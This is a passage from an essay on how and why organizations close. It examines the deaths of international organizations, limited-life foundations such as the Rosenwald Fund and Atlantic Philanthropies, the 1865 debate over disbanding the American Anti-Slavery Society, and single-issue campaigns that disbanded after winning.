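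Unlike most of the agency studies, this one records how each organization ended. Successors replaced 61 of them, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Another 40 merged with other bodies or were absorbed by them, and 48 fell into disuse. Member states dissolved 58, including the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Only four expired because their founding treaties ran out, as the treaty of the European Coal and Steel Community did in 2002. For most of the few remaining organizations, the cause is unknown.

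An international organization's member states are its founders and usually govern it together, so their decision to dissolve it is much closer to self-termination than an act of Congress abolishing an agency. Dissolutions and expiries together make up 62 cases, or 28 percent of the deaths and 11 percent of all the organizations. These figures are best read as an upper limit on self-termination, because they include organizations that had little choice. A body can also count as dissolved when all but two of its members have left, and the Warsaw Pact's members voted to end an alliance whose political basis had already collapsed.

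*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) counts 216 deaths of international organizations and finds that the leading immediate cause is an outside shock, such as a war or a depression. The timing of the deaths also points to outside causes. Between 1914 and 1923, organizations died at a rate equal to 35 percent of the existing population per decade, while none died in the quiet years from 1924 to 1928. Young organizations, those with few members, and those without strong central structures were the most likely to die.

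Organizations with a narrow purpose also died more often than those with a broad one. This agrees with Zald and Ash's expectation that a specific goal makes an organization easier to end, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues instead that an organization with many functions can drop one and carry on with the others. Technical bodies are an exception. Their work is often narrow, but it has no natural end, and they tend to last, probably because states need common standards for things like weights and road signs even when they are fighting.

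Size and importance also help an organization survive. According to *The Death of Major International Organizations*, only 21 major international organizations have died since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones.

Counting organizations only as alive or dead misses those that still exist in name but do very little. The political scientist Julia Gray (2018) calls these "zombies" and found that only about half of international economic organizations were functioning properly. The rest were zombies or dead. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats an organization as dead after ten years without activity, because most organizations idle for that long never resume. Some do, such as the Arab Maghreb Union, which stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed in 2012.

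The Corporation for Public Broadcasting's board dissolved the corporation completely to avoid leaving it dormant. A count based on signs of activity would record the corporation as ended in either case.

### Charities

There is no comparable figure for American charities. Without a definitive record of closures, nobody can calculate what share of closed charities shut down because their mission was complete, and Searing's eight selected cases are too few to estimate it.

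Asking the people who ran closed charities would help, but their answers would need checking. A former board member explaining a closure would rather say that the work was done than that donations ran out, and often both are partly true. Full Frame's board had principled reasons for closing, but its budget was also falling. If a survey made respondents choose between "mission completed" and "lack of funds", the percentage for each would depend heavily on who filled in the form.

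### Foundations that plan to close

Foundations are the only kind of organization that researchers have regularly asked about plans to close. Researchers can ask this because an endowment lets a foundation choose between closing and continuing indefinitely.

*A Date Certain* (Loh and Buteau, 2017), a report from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, estimates that roughly one in ten of the larger American foundations plans to operate for a limited time. The estimate draws on a 2009 survey by Francie Ostrower for the Urban Institute, a 2009 Foundation Center survey of family foundations, and a 2013 survey by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, so the data are well over a decade old. The Foundation Center also found that a quarter of family foundations had not yet decided whether to limit their lifespan, so the true share could have changed considerably as those foundations made their decisions.

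Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Strategic Time Horizons in Philanthropy* (2021), a guide for donors, describes limited lives as increasingly popular but gives no new percentage. It says that perpetuity remains the most common model and that many foundations adopt it by default. Reasons for choosing it include involving later generations of the founder's family and having an effect over a longer period. The guide recommends that even perpetual foundations periodically reconsider whether to continue. A survey that asks only about plans could easily count a foundation as having chosen perpetuity when it has never discussed the question.

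Foundation chief executives are mostly unenthusiastic about closing their foundations. In surveys by the Center for Effective Philanthropy in 2013 and 2016, only about one in six thought that spending down held substantial promise for increasing foundations' impact. It ranked last of seven practices in the first survey and 23rd of 24 in the second, where it also had the largest share of "not sure" answers, at 19 percent. Michels would have expected executives to doubt a practice that would eventually abolish their own jobs, but their doubts may still be justified.

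For *A Date Certain*, Loh and Buteau looked for foundations that had already decided to close. They began with a list kept by Duke University and selected those that planned to close between 2016 and 2026, had staff, and had a leader they could reach by email, which left 18 leaders. Fifteen (83 percent) filled in a questionnaire, and 11 also agreed to an interview. The response rate is high, but the sample is small and leaves out foundations without staff. One of the 11 foundations interviewed, the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, also paid for the research. Because their foundations had already committed to closing, the leaders were likely to speak well of the idea.

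Most of these leaders said the main reason was to have a greater impact. Some founders wanted to see results in their lifetime, or thought the problems were urgent and later donors could deal with later needs. One wanted the money spent by people who had known him and shared his values, so that the foundation would not drift from its mission. The report does not list finishing the work among the reasons. Limited-life foundations therefore offer good evidence about closing on a set date, but very little about how an organization recognizes that its job is done.

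The donors made or initiated the decision at seven of the 11 foundations. A donor can end the organization without losing his living, and he probably cares more about its purpose than a hired executive does. In the terms of the earlier illustration, he has a small P and a large w, so he is the sort of person who would vote to close.

Going by the dates that Loh and Buteau list, only three of the 11 had decided on a limited life by the time they opened. The other eight decided 3 to 52 years later. This gives some support to the idea that an established organization can choose to close, but the list includes only organizations that did, and nobody counted the boards that considered closing and decided against it.

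The survey recorded intentions, and only one of the 11 had closed when the report came out. Closing dates can also move in either direction. After the market crash of 2008, one foundation brought its date forward from 2026 to 2019 to avoid cutting its annual spending. The Queen Elizabeth Diamond Jubilee Trust, a British example in the guide from Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, extended its planned life from five years to seven because it needed time to hire staff and raise money. Another foundation missed its spending targets four years in a row because it couldn't find enough good ways to use the money. These explanations are sensible, but a board that had become reluctant to close could have given the same ones.

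## Foundations that spent all their money and closed

The argument against perpetual endowments is much older than the limited-life foundation. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later finance minister to Louis XVI, made it in 1757 in an article for the French *Encyclopédie*. He thought founders were often vain, but his main objection was that even well-meaning founders cannot pass on their zeal to the people who later run the institution, and cannot know what their country will need in two hundred years. Turgot concluded that a government may put old endowments to new uses or, better still, abolish them.

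John Stuart Mill, writing in 1833 and again in 1869, accepted that founders cannot see far into the future. He thought the state should respect their instructions for a time and then be free to redirect the money. But he also defended endowments against people who wanted to get rid of them, because an endowment can pay for things that neither the market nor the majority would support. He therefore favored revising an outdated endowment's purpose and continuing to use the money.

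Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune as president of the mail-order company Sears, Roebuck, thought donors should make sure their money ran out. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Crusade*, he explained his views in two essays, one for the large readership of the Saturday Evening Post and one for the more intellectual Atlantic Monthly. JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929), a Jewish news bulletin, printed long extracts from the Post essay. Rosenwald argued that storing up money for the distant future showed a lack of confidence in later generations, who would be as humane and able as his own. He also objected to letting the fortunes of his day interfere in the nation's affairs 500 or 1,000 years later. Experts he had hired to study the history of endowments reported discouraging findings. Mismanagement was part of the trouble, but he worried more about rapidly changing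 conditions, which could make an admirable project "not only useless but vicious tomorrow".

In another statement that JTA reported, he did accept endowments for colleges, which need steady support, as long as the trustees could spend some of the principal. Like Mill, he trusted living people to adapt a gift to new needs.

### Problems that outlast a deadline

Defenders of perpetual foundations reply that some problems will outlast any deadline. A foundation that has spent decades learning about poverty or disease loses much of that knowledge when it closes. The needs of future people also count. Rosenwald trusted future donors to meet those needs, but that requires enough donors who care about the right things, and unpopular or obscure causes cannot rely on finding them.

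*Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010) quotes a staff member at Atlantic, a foundation that closed in 2020, on whether to spend money now or invest it and spend it later. The staff member compared how fast the money would grow with how fast the benefits of a grant would grow. Those benefits can compound, for instance when healthier children grow up to earn more and raise healthier children of their own. If the benefits grow faster than the money would have grown in the market, spending now does more good.

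This test is hard to pass over long periods. Atlantic expected to earn nearly 6 percent a year after inflation. At 6 percent, a dollar doubles about every twelve years and becomes about $339 in a century, and few grants can produce benefits that keep growing that fast for so long. But a typical perpetual foundation pays out about 5 percent of its endowment every year rather than saving it all for a century, so the choice is between spending a lot soon and spending a modest amount every year indefinitely. One of Atlantic's trustees admitted to Proscio that nobody had shown with evidence that one big grant today is worth more than five smaller ones later.

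Whether a foundation should spend all its money and close probably depends on the problem it addresses. An epidemic costs more to stop the longer it spreads, which favors spending early. Poverty in old age affects each new generation, so it is hard to see why people who are old now should get all the money.

Turgot and Mill gave the state the final say on how long a foundation should last. A study of the debate published by the Capital Research Center (1998) argues that foundations should last no more than 25 years after their donors die, but it opposes any law requiring this and leaves the choice to donors.

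### The Rosenwald Fund

Rosenwald set up his Fund in 1917 and reorganized it ten years later, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes. He hired Edwin Embree, a former vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, to run it, brought in trustees from outside his family, and imposed term limits on every trustee except himself. He then added $2 million in Sears shares, which raised the Fund's assets to $20 million, and told the trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. They were free to finish sooner, and Rosenwald told JTA that they might decide to give the whole fund away within five years.

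The Fund is best known for its schools. Southern states spent far less on Black children than on white ones, and the Fund offered part of the cost of a new school if local people and the public authorities paid the rest. By 1932 it had helped to build nearly 5,000 schools in fifteen states. The program's buildings cost $28 million, of which the Fund contributed about $4.3 million. Black residents, most of them poor, gave slightly more than the Fund did, and taxes covered most of the rest. Local school authorities ran the schools, so the schools could survive without the Fund. The Fund also paid for fellowships, mostly for Black writers, artists and scholars, including Langston Hughes and Ralph Bunche.

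The Fund's wealth was mostly in Sears shares, which were worth about $40 million just before the crash of 1929 and then lost most of their value. The Fund had to cut back and ask other foundations for help keeping promises it had already made.

Rosenwald died in January 1932, which made 1957 the deadline. The trustees finished in 1948, nine years early, after spending about $22 million. They could have slowed the grants and kept their positions for another nine years, so this is fairly good evidence that trustees will carry out a dead donor's wish to close. The Fund closed because it had used up its money, while Southern schools were still segregated by law, so its closing is not evidence that its work was done. Rosenwald's name faded from public view, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation notes, while the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations still make grants under their founders' names.

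### The Olin Foundation and the fear of later trustees

John M. Olin, who ran a chemicals and ammunition company, had a more political reason to limit his foundation's lifespan. He created it in 1953, and in the 1970s he began using it to defend free enterprise, which he believed American universities had come to despise. He feared that trustees he had never met would one day spend his money on causes he opposed.

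Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board at the end of 1976, after more than thirty years as a trustee. The foundation's money came from the car company his grandfather had founded, but the family no longer controlled the board. In his resignation letter, Ford called the foundation a creature of capitalism and complained that its work showed little recognition of the fact. John Olin, who was in his eighties, took this as a warning. He recruited William Simon, a former Treasury Secretary, to lead his own foundation, and asked for all its money to be spent within about a generation of his death.

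Olin died in 1982, and his foundation closed in 2005 after giving away roughly $370 million. It paid for programs in law and economics at leading universities and was an early supporter of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald’s Timeless Legacy of Donor Intent* presents Olin as a follower of Rosenwald. Both men set a limit of about 25 years, but for different reasons. Rosenwald wanted later generations to be free to meet new needs, while Olin expected trustees to drift from his aims and wanted to prevent that.

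Whether Olin's fear was a good reason to close depends on whether a donor's views should bind a charity. The Ford Foundation's trustees could answer that its charter dedicated the money to the public welfare and never mentioned capitalism. On their view, a foundation that changes its views over forty years is doing what Mill wanted of endowments. A deadline prevents both that kind of learning and the drift Olin feared. The people who ran his foundation kept to his program for 23 years after he died, so the method appears to work for about a generation, though nobody can know what their successors would have done.

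### How Atlantic reached its decision

Far more is known about the closing of the Atlantic Philanthropies than about the other two. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Lessons Learned* explains that the foundation commissioned seven reports on its final years from Tony Proscio, a consultant working with Duke University. Atlantic's funding is a reason for caution, but Proscio interviewed most people anonymously and recorded much that reflects poorly on Atlantic. His reports are more reliable on how the closing went than on whether it did more good than slower giving would have.

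Chuck Feeney made his money in duty-free shops. In 1984, while still in his fifties, he gave nearly all of it to a foundation he had created in Bermuda two years earlier. He disliked explaining himself, so he handed his associates copies of an 1889 essay in which the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie mocks rich men who part with their money only when they die. In October 1999 he formally told the board for the first time that he wanted the foundation to close, reading out a statement of about 200 words. He said grants were approaching $400 million a year, and he proposed raising them to $450 million and limiting the foundation's life to 20 to 30 years. The board agreed in principle without a vote. One trustee told Proscio that the others revered Feeney too much to oppose him.

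When John Healy became chief executive in 2001, he found that the foundation was spending fast enough to exhaust its endowment, though it had never decided to do so. He warned the board that this would cause trouble, because the staff could work out that the money would run out and grantees deserved honesty. In January 2002 the trustees went through the numbers. An endowment of $4 billion that earns 5.6 percent a year can pay out $400 million a year for about 15 years. At Feeney's $450 million a year, it would last less than 13, well short of the 20 to 30 he had in mind. A perpetual foundation of the same size, paying out 5 percent, would give only $200 million a year. The trustees chose to give $400 million a year and spend down the endowment over 15 to 18 years, still without a formal resolution.

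Atlantic's leaders worried that later boards would dilute the mission, and that a foundation with no need to raise money or answer to anyone would become "sclerotic", as Harvey Dale, Atlantic's first chief executive, put it. Feeney wanted the pleasure of seeing results, and many people at Atlantic believed that doing something big now would achieve more than making small grants indefinitely. None of these reasons for closing concerned how long the problems would last. The trustees chose to work on aging, disadvantaged children, public health and human rights, none of which has an end in sight. Proscio found that the staff's strategy papers would have needed few changes to suit a perpetual foundation.

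### Matching the money to a date

A foundation with a closing date has less time to recover from a loss. Atlantic held mostly shares when the market fell between 2000 and 2003, just as its trustees were settling on a date. In 2003 the board decided to rely on hedge funds and private equity, looking for managers who aimed to make a steady return whatever the market did. Inflation-linked bonds that matured as the grants fell due would have been safest, but they yielded only about 2 percent after inflation.

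Late in 2006 Atlantic sold its remaining market-linked investments, worth nearly $750 million. Some observers thought this was too soon, because share prices were still rising steeply. In the financial crisis that followed, Atlantic's endowment fell 16 percent from peak to trough, while many similar institutions lost twice as much.

Atlantic had more trouble controlling its spending than its investments. In September 2005, after a run of exceptional grants, Healy and the chief investment officer showed the board how long the money would last under different conditions.

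| Investment returns after inflation | Grants kept to budget | Grants $20 million a year over budget for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: 6.5% a year | Money lasts through 2016 | Money lasts through 2016 |
| Lackluster: nothing until the end of 2006, then normal | Money lasts through 2016 | One year less |
| Bad: nothing in the first year, a 10% loss in the next, then normal | One year less | Two years less |

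The board agreed to meet its targets for new grants and not exceed them. Grants went over target in each of the next three years, by more than $100 million in 2008. Strong markets hid the problem until the crisis.

Atlantic was vulnerable because it had limited the grants it promised each year but not the cash it paid out. By June 2009 it owed about $850 million on grants it had already made. Its investment staff had warned that, in the worst case, it might within a few years be unable to keep those promises. It then capped its annual payments at just under $550 million for 2009, lowering the cap to $400 million by 2012.

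Dale, who was still a trustee, questioned whether Atlantic had to turn everything into cash. In 2007 he suggested holding riskier investments for longer and giving any that were left to another charity, which could wait for them to pay off. Other trustees were skeptical, and one called the idea "shadow perpetuity". *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020) describes how Atlantic eventually did something similar with one large grantee. It still owed Cornell University $120 million of a $350 million grant for a campus in New York City, and it settled the debt with its entire remaining private equity portfolio, worth almost $160 million. Cornell paid back the difference as the investments produced cash. Atlantic converted most of its other investments to cash by the end of 2016. It accepted that this might mean giving up tens of millions of dollars in earnings, because it could no longer afford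 investment losses.

### Keeping the staff to the end

In 2002, Healy told his staff that the organization would close and that its programs were about to change. He expected them to take the news badly, but only the program changes bothered them. Most did not expect to be in the same job fifteen years later anyway.

As the end approached, and after several rounds of job cuts, employees began to suspect that any day might be their last, according to *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2014). Atlantic had already replaced its confidential severance policy, which staff believed managers applied unevenly, with a published formula that gave more to longer-serving employees. Anyone who left within three months of their planned date still received the full amount. In 2013 managers gave every employee a projected end date and limited departures to June and December, so that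 people were not saying goodbye to a colleague every few weeks.

Departing employees could apply for a fellowship at another organization in one of Atlantic's fields. Atlantic paid 80 to 100 percent of the usual salary there for up to a year. The first fellowship went to its receptionist, who joined a human rights organization and later received an offer of a permanent job.

Employees mostly reacted better than managers had feared, partly because many of their jobs were due to end later than they had expected. Some resented learning that colleagues had later end dates. To managers' surprise, some people disliked having their jobs extended because they wanted a fixed date to plan around. The number of staff fell from 124 in 2010 to about 21 in March 2018.

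Atlantic's employees had no vote on whether to close, and the trustees had made that decision ten years before the new severance plan. The plan helped keep people working until the end, but it is not evidence that good severance persuades anyone to vote for closing.

### What went wrong at Atlantic

Atlantic had a closing date for about nine years before its leaders agreed on how to close. Healy set up a planning team in 2005, but it stopped meeting early in 2007, soon after Gara LaMarche succeeded him and began a review of the programs. In June 2008, LaMarche wrote to the board that Atlantic had no plan for leaving the fields and countries where it worked. More than two years after the team stopped meeting, employees were still telling Proscio that it met every month and might soon announce who would stay. In *2020 Hindsights* (2018), a collection of self-critical lessons, the foundation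 concedes that it kept making grants into 2011 much as before, sometimes "as if we were a perpetual foundation".

Setting a closing date also did not settle who was in charge at Atlantic. Feeney liked to act on opportunities as he found them, and sometimes decided on a grant before the board had finished discussing it. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The moral authority of a living donor* describes how the conflict reached a crisis in 2011. An anonymous writer claiming to speak for Feeney's friends threatened to make the dispute public, and nine staff members sent the board a letter questioning recent decisions. LaMarche resigned midyear, and the board's chairman left within a month. Feeney left the board too, but his longtime associate Christopher Oechsli became president. Donors usually set a time limit because they fear what will happen after they die, but this dispute over the donor's wishes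 broke out while Feeney was still attending meetings.

Under Oechsli, the board changed its plan for closing Atlantic. The original plan was to reduce grants gradually so that grantees could adjust. The new plan ended the regular programs sooner and added a burst of large final grants, some to organizations that Atlantic had never supported. Some grantees whose funding had stopped wrongly assumed that they could apply for the new money.

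Atlantic also misjudged how much time and how many people its work needed. It took on an American school reform project that it could not finish before it closed. Some grantees had to scramble for money after it left long projects where it had been the only major funder. It hired too many people between 2004 and 2010, then cut too fast and had to recruit again to monitor the last grants and start its final program. The Atlantic Philanthropies drew these lessons from its own staff and board and interviewed no grantees, so it may well understate how much the closing hurt them.

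South African gay and lesbian groups got better warning. Atlantic was their biggest funder, and in October 2009 it brought them together for three days to plan how they would survive without it. One option was a new local foundation that would collect money from many donors. One of Atlantic's managers told Proscio that grantees were owed notice and help with planning but could not be promised any particular outcome.

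Atlantic made its last grant commitment in December 2016, according to Oechsli's *Making and Living History*. The $7 million was for a Cornell student program that had also received Atlantic's first grant, in 1982. By the time Feeney signed the dissolution papers in September 2020, Atlantic had given away more than $8 billion. Oechsli's *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off* puts the cost of its final project, a worldwide set of leadership fellowships, at more than $740 million. Other institutions now run the fellowships, so a sizable part of Feeney's fortune remains under other people's control after the foundation's closure.

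### The Gates Foundation's movable date

The Gates Foundation is far larger than any of these and is due to close on December 31, 2045. Its first charter called for it to close some decades after the deaths of Bill and Melinda Gates, and the rule later became 20 years after Bill Gates's death. Gates replaced that rule with the fixed date in May 2025. Because he was still alive in 2026, the old rule would have kept the foundation open until at least 2046.

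The Gates Foundation intends to spend another $200 billion before it closes in 2045, twice what it spent in its first 25 years, according to *The road to 2045*, a letter from its chief executive. Its 2026 budget is a record $9 billion. It capped operating costs at $1.25 billion a year, about 14 percent of that budget, and planned to cut up to 500 of its roughly 2,375 positions by 2030. A program on economic mobility in the United States ended in 2025, and the foundation's work on access to banking will end in 2030.

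Gates brought the closing date forward, but a fixed date doesn't stop whoever set it from moving it back. The foundation hopes that by 2045 no mother or child will die of a preventable cause and the world will have eradicated malaria. Yet in its letter, the foundation also says that child deaths almost certainly rose in 2025, for the first time this century. If malaria is still killing children in 2044, the foundation's leaders will have a strong argument for staying open a few more years, whatever their motives.

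Rosenwald died in 1932, so he could not later reconsider his deadline, which his trustees had accepted as a condition of his gift. Gates will be 90 when his own deadline arrives and may still be alive to reconsider it. He would face some embarrassment if he moved the date after announcing it so publicly, and governments and charities that had planned around it would have grounds to complain.

### Who held the power to close

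Smaller foundations have made the same choice. Luc Hoffmann, an heir to the Roche pharmaceutical fortune, created the MAVA foundation in Switzerland in 1994 to protect nature. MAVA made its last grants in 2022, six years after he died. The Wallace Global Fund, an American supporter of progressive causes, has chosen to spend its endowment and close. In Canada, the Ivey Foundation announced in 2022 that it would give away its endowment of about C$100 million by the end of 2027, because it thought money spent on climate change would do more good now than later.

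Much of the history of these closings comes from people with a stake in how the closings are remembered. Embree helped write the Rosenwald Fund's history, one of Rosenwald's grandsons wrote his biography, and Atlantic paid for both the Duke reports and its own volumes of lessons. Atlantic's volumes are the most candid, but even they contain little about what grantees would have achieved with smaller grants over a longer period.

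The donors also had unusual power over the decision. Rosenwald and Olin set their own time limits and chose people to carry them out. Feeney had given his money away irrevocably, and by 2011 he disagreed with most of his board, but he still got the changes he wanted. Ivey is a partial exception because the foundation had existed for 75 years without a closing date and its founder was long dead, though his family still led it. None of these decisions to give up an endowment came from salaried executives with no donor or family above them.

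## Campaigns that disbanded after winning

Someone has to declare that a campaign has won, whereas a foundation that spends down closes when its money is gone, at a time its accountants can predict. A campaign's supporters may have joined with different ideas of what winning meant. Members of the American Anti-Slavery Society argued about this in public in May 1865.

### The quarrel in the American Anti-Slavery Society

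William Lloyd Garrison, a Boston printer and editor, helped found the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833, two years after he started his weekly paper, The Liberator. By the spring of 1865, the Civil War was ending, and Congress had sent the states the Thirteenth Amendment, which would abolish slavery throughout the country.

*Annual Meeting of the American Anti-Slavery Society*, the official call to that year's gathering by Garrison, Wendell Phillips and Burleigh, presented members with a choice of three dates for closing the Society. Some wanted to dissolve it at the meeting, because the states were almost certain to ratify the amendment. Others wanted to wait until the government proclaimed the amendment ratified. A third group wanted to continue until Black Americans had all their civil rights. Garrison led the first group, and Phillips, a Boston lawyer and prominent orator in the movement,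 led the third.

Henry Clarke Wright, another veteran of the movement, had sent Garrison his vote by letter in March. He was sad to see the Society disband but thought it fitting that it should die along with slavery. Garrison made the same case to the meeting, calling it "an anomaly, a solecism, an absurdity" to keep up an anti-slavery society once slavery was dead. He agreed that abolitionists should work for Black men's right to vote, but he thought they could do it through other organizations. A week before the meeting, Oliver Johnson, who edited the Society's newspaper, the National Anti-Slavery Standard, had written to Garrison urging him to be "clear and emphatic" that they were adjusting to meet their duties better, not shirking them. Johnson also advised him to bring up Black suffrage when it would give him an advantage over Phillips.

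Phillips offered his own resolution, to continue until "the liberty of the negro" was "beyond peril". His most effective ally was Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and later worked as a paid agent of the Society. In his speech on the second morning, *In What New Skin Will the Old Snake Come Forth?*, Douglass argued from the Society's own history. One of its first assignments for him had been to campaign in Rhode Island against a proposed state constitution because it contained the word "white". Abolitionists in Massachusetts had petitioned to strike the same word from the marriage law. They had all called this anti-slavery work, and he did not see why it had stopped being so. He also quoted Edmund Quincy, now on Garrison's side, who had declared more than twenty years earlier that Massachusetts was a slave state as long as the word "white" was on its statute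 book.

Douglass then said that "slavery is not abolished until the black man has the ballot." He argued that under the amendment, Southern legislatures could still forbid Black people to testify in court, which would let a white man commit any violence he liked in a Black family's house, provided that no white person saw it. They could also bar Black people from owning guns, meeting or voting. Illinois, Indiana and Ohio had passed laws against Black testimony, so he saw no reason to expect better of the South.

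Garrison based his argument mainly on the Society's name. Its 1833 constitution supported Douglass better than the name did, because the stated aims included civil equality as well as the end of slavery.

The delegates rejected Garrison's resolution by 118 votes to 48. They still wanted him as president, and his nomination met with "tumultuous applause", according to The Liberator Files' *Continued record of AASS meeting*, but he declined and Phillips took his place. Charles Lenox Remond, another prominent Black abolitionist, had also spoken for continuing the society. In a letter written during the meeting, Garrison complained that Remond had given a "querulous, fault-finding talk".

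Garrison, the Society's president, asked to end it, whereas Michels would have expected its leaders to cling to it. Johnson supported Garrison even though he worked for the Society's paper, and two weeks after the vote he wrote that he had no definite plans for his future. He also accused Phillips of leading an "anti-Garrison faction". Leaders can also have private reasons for closing an organization. Garrison was 59, and a mob had once dragged him through Boston for his opinions. He could retire as the man who had won if the Society closed in 1865, but might retire in the middle of a defeat if it went on for another ten years.

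Garrison could close his own paper, The Liberator, without a vote. He kept printing it until the government proclaimed the amendment in December 1865, the second of the three dates in the call, and published the last issue on December 29, after 35 years.

The majority had voted to keep the Society going, but members of the minority left, and Phillips inherited an organization that Stewart (2000) calls "much depleted" in the biographical article *Phillips, Wendell*. Phillips campaigned for Black equality for the next five years, until 1870, when the states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment, which barred them from denying anyone the vote because of race. The Society held its last meeting that April.

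### What happened to the freed people

Taken literally, Garrison's claim in May 1865 was a few months early, because slavery remained legal in Kentucky and Delaware until December. He was right that it would not return as a legal institution, and if ending legal slavery was the Society's whole purpose, the Society had very nearly finished.

Douglass was much closer to the truth about what white Southerners would do next. In November 1865 Mississippi began passing laws that required Black workers to have written proof of employment and let sheriffs hire out anyone who could not pay a fine for vagrancy. The state also barred most Black people from keeping guns. Douglass was slightly too pessimistic about testimony, since Mississippi did admit Black witnesses in some cases involving Black people.

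These laws, which several other states copied, helped turn Congress against President Andrew Johnson's lenient treatment of the South. Congress passed a civil rights act in 1866, placed most of the former Confederate states under military rule until they let Black men vote, and proposed two more amendments. Phillips's Society pressed for such measures from outside, but it is hard to say how much difference it made, because Republicans in Congress had their own reasons to act, including a need for Southern votes. The events after 1865 clearly show that the work was unfinished, but they are much weaker evidence that the Society itself had to do it.

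Garrison's best argument was that others would take over, and to some extent they did, as freedmen's aid societies ran many schools in the South. But relief and teaching were different work from campaigning for the vote, and the national federation of these societies, in which Garrison became a vice president, disbanded in 1869. On balance, Phillips and Douglass had the better case. Keeping the Society open had little downside, and closing it would have let Northern politicians say that even the abolitionists thought the matter was settled.

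By that reasoning, closing in 1870 is also hard to defend. Phillips's resolution had committed the society to continue until Black liberty was beyond peril, and in 1870 the Ku Klux Klan was already attacking Black voters. In 1877 the last federal troops stopped protecting Republican governments in the South. From 1890 Southern states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests, which got around the amendment because they did not mention race. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

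Phillips could fairly have replied that nobody's liberty is ever beyond peril. If the members had read his resolution strictly, they could never have closed the Society. In practice they used the ratification of an amendment as their test, which anyone could check but which guaranteed far less than they had promised to wait for. Both dates its leaders chose for victory turned out to be too early for the people they were trying to help, though a small society of aging reformers probably could not have prevented the loss of the vote.

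### Campaigns for one change in the law

Later campaigns avoided much of this argument because they had narrower goals. William Stayton, a former naval officer, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment in 1918. It sought to repeal the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the making and sale of alcohol, and it grew powerful in the late 1920s, when the du Pont brothers and their business associate John Raskob began financing it. On December 5, 1933, Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify repeal, and the Association closed at the end of the month.

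Several states kept their own bans on alcohol, Mississippi until 1966, but this gave the Association no reason to continue because it had always said that the states should decide. Its members could all see that they had won, and none of them argued, as Phillips had, that they had really been campaigning for something larger.

The Anti-Saloon League, the Association's main opponent, had instead stayed open after getting Prohibition into the Constitution in 1919, because someone had to make sure officials enforced it. This was a reasonable decision, and an organization descended from the League still exists, but the League could not prevent the amendment's repeal. Staying open may not be enough to protect a campaign's victory once the public has changed its mind.

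Evan Wolfson, a lawyer who had argued for same-sex couples' right to marry since he was a student, founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 with the single goal of winning that right throughout the United States. He said the campaign would close once it won. The Supreme Court ruled for same-sex couples on June 26, 2015, and the campaign shut down over the following months. It gave its records to Yale University and left its website online as a guide for other movements. It also took part in an oral history project at the University of California, Berkeley, which interviewed its staff and allies while their memories were fresh.

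Propel Nonprofits' *Strategic Sunsetting*, a guide for charities in Minnesota, allows at least six months for closing an organization. It recommends telling large donors personally before telling the public, and offering severance or bonuses so that enough employees stay to finish the work. Its main example of a completed mission is Project 515, a state campaign named after the 515 Minnesota laws it said discriminated against same-sex couples. John Larsen, one of its founders, recalled saying "we want to go out of business". Minnesota legalized same-sex marriage in 2013, and Project 515 closed soon afterward to make room for groups doing other work on gay and transgender rights.

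In many states in 2015, an employer could legally fire a man for marrying his male partner, even though the marriage itself was legal. But national organizations with broader aims were already working on discrimination, so a marriage campaign could close and leave that work to them. Phillips faced a similar problem in 1865 and 1870, but he had no equally strong organization to hand his work to.

A legal victory may not be permanent either. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it should also reconsider its same-sex marriage ruling. Congress responded with a law requiring the federal government and every state to recognize existing same-sex marriages, and in November 2025 the Court declined a request to overrule that ruling. Freedom to Marry had closed years earlier, and other groups and politicians defended the ruling.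 That is encouraging, though same-sex marriage also had much wider public support than Black suffrage had in the 1870s.

Ira Gessel started the Committee to End Pay Toilets in America in Dayton, Ohio, in 1970, when he was nineteen. Public toilets often had coin locks that took a dime, and the committee objected that people should not have to pay to relieve themselves. Feminists pointed out that urinals were usually free. Membership cost 25 cents and came with a newsletter called the Free Toilet Paper. At its largest, the committee had about 1,500 members in seven chapters. Chicago's council voted 37 to 8 to ban pay toilets in 1973, and by June 1976 twelve states had done the same. The committee then disbanded, and Gessel said it had "essentially achieved our victory".

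The committee had only "essentially" succeeded, since 38 states still had no ban. The number of bans was not in dispute, but Gessel and his colleagues had to decide how many were enough. Their judgment seems to have been sound, because pay toilets largely disappeared from the country. Critics have since complained that owners did not replace them with free ones, and that Americans now have fewer public toilets of any kind than people in countries that kept the charge. If the purpose was to let people without a dime use a toilet, the bans may have worked against it. The committee measured its progress by the disappearance of the locks, and it closed before anyone could see how the bans would affect the number of public toilets.

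Charities that provide things rather than campaign for them can also choose a countable goal. In 2011 Nonprofit Quarterly described Out2Play, which had built 120 playgrounds in New York City and was running out of places that needed one. It planned to build about 40 more, then "declare victory and go home", leaving an endowment for their upkeep. The same article mentions Malaria No More, which provides bed nets and had linked its closing to projections about the end of malaria. The disease did not end as projected, and Malaria No More was still working a decade later. It had less control over its goal than Out2Play did, because ending malaria depends on mosquitoes, governments and other people's money.

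### Campaigns that set themselves a date

British campaigners started Jubilee 2000 in the 1990s to persuade rich countries to cancel the unpayable debts of the poorest ones by the millennium. Its name combines that deadline with the biblical jubilee, a year in which creditors forgave debts. In May 1998 around 70,000 people formed a human chain around the meeting of the leading industrial countries in Birmingham, and the campaign eventually collected about 24 million signatures worldwide. In 1999 the leaders of those countries promised to bring total debt relief to $100 billion.

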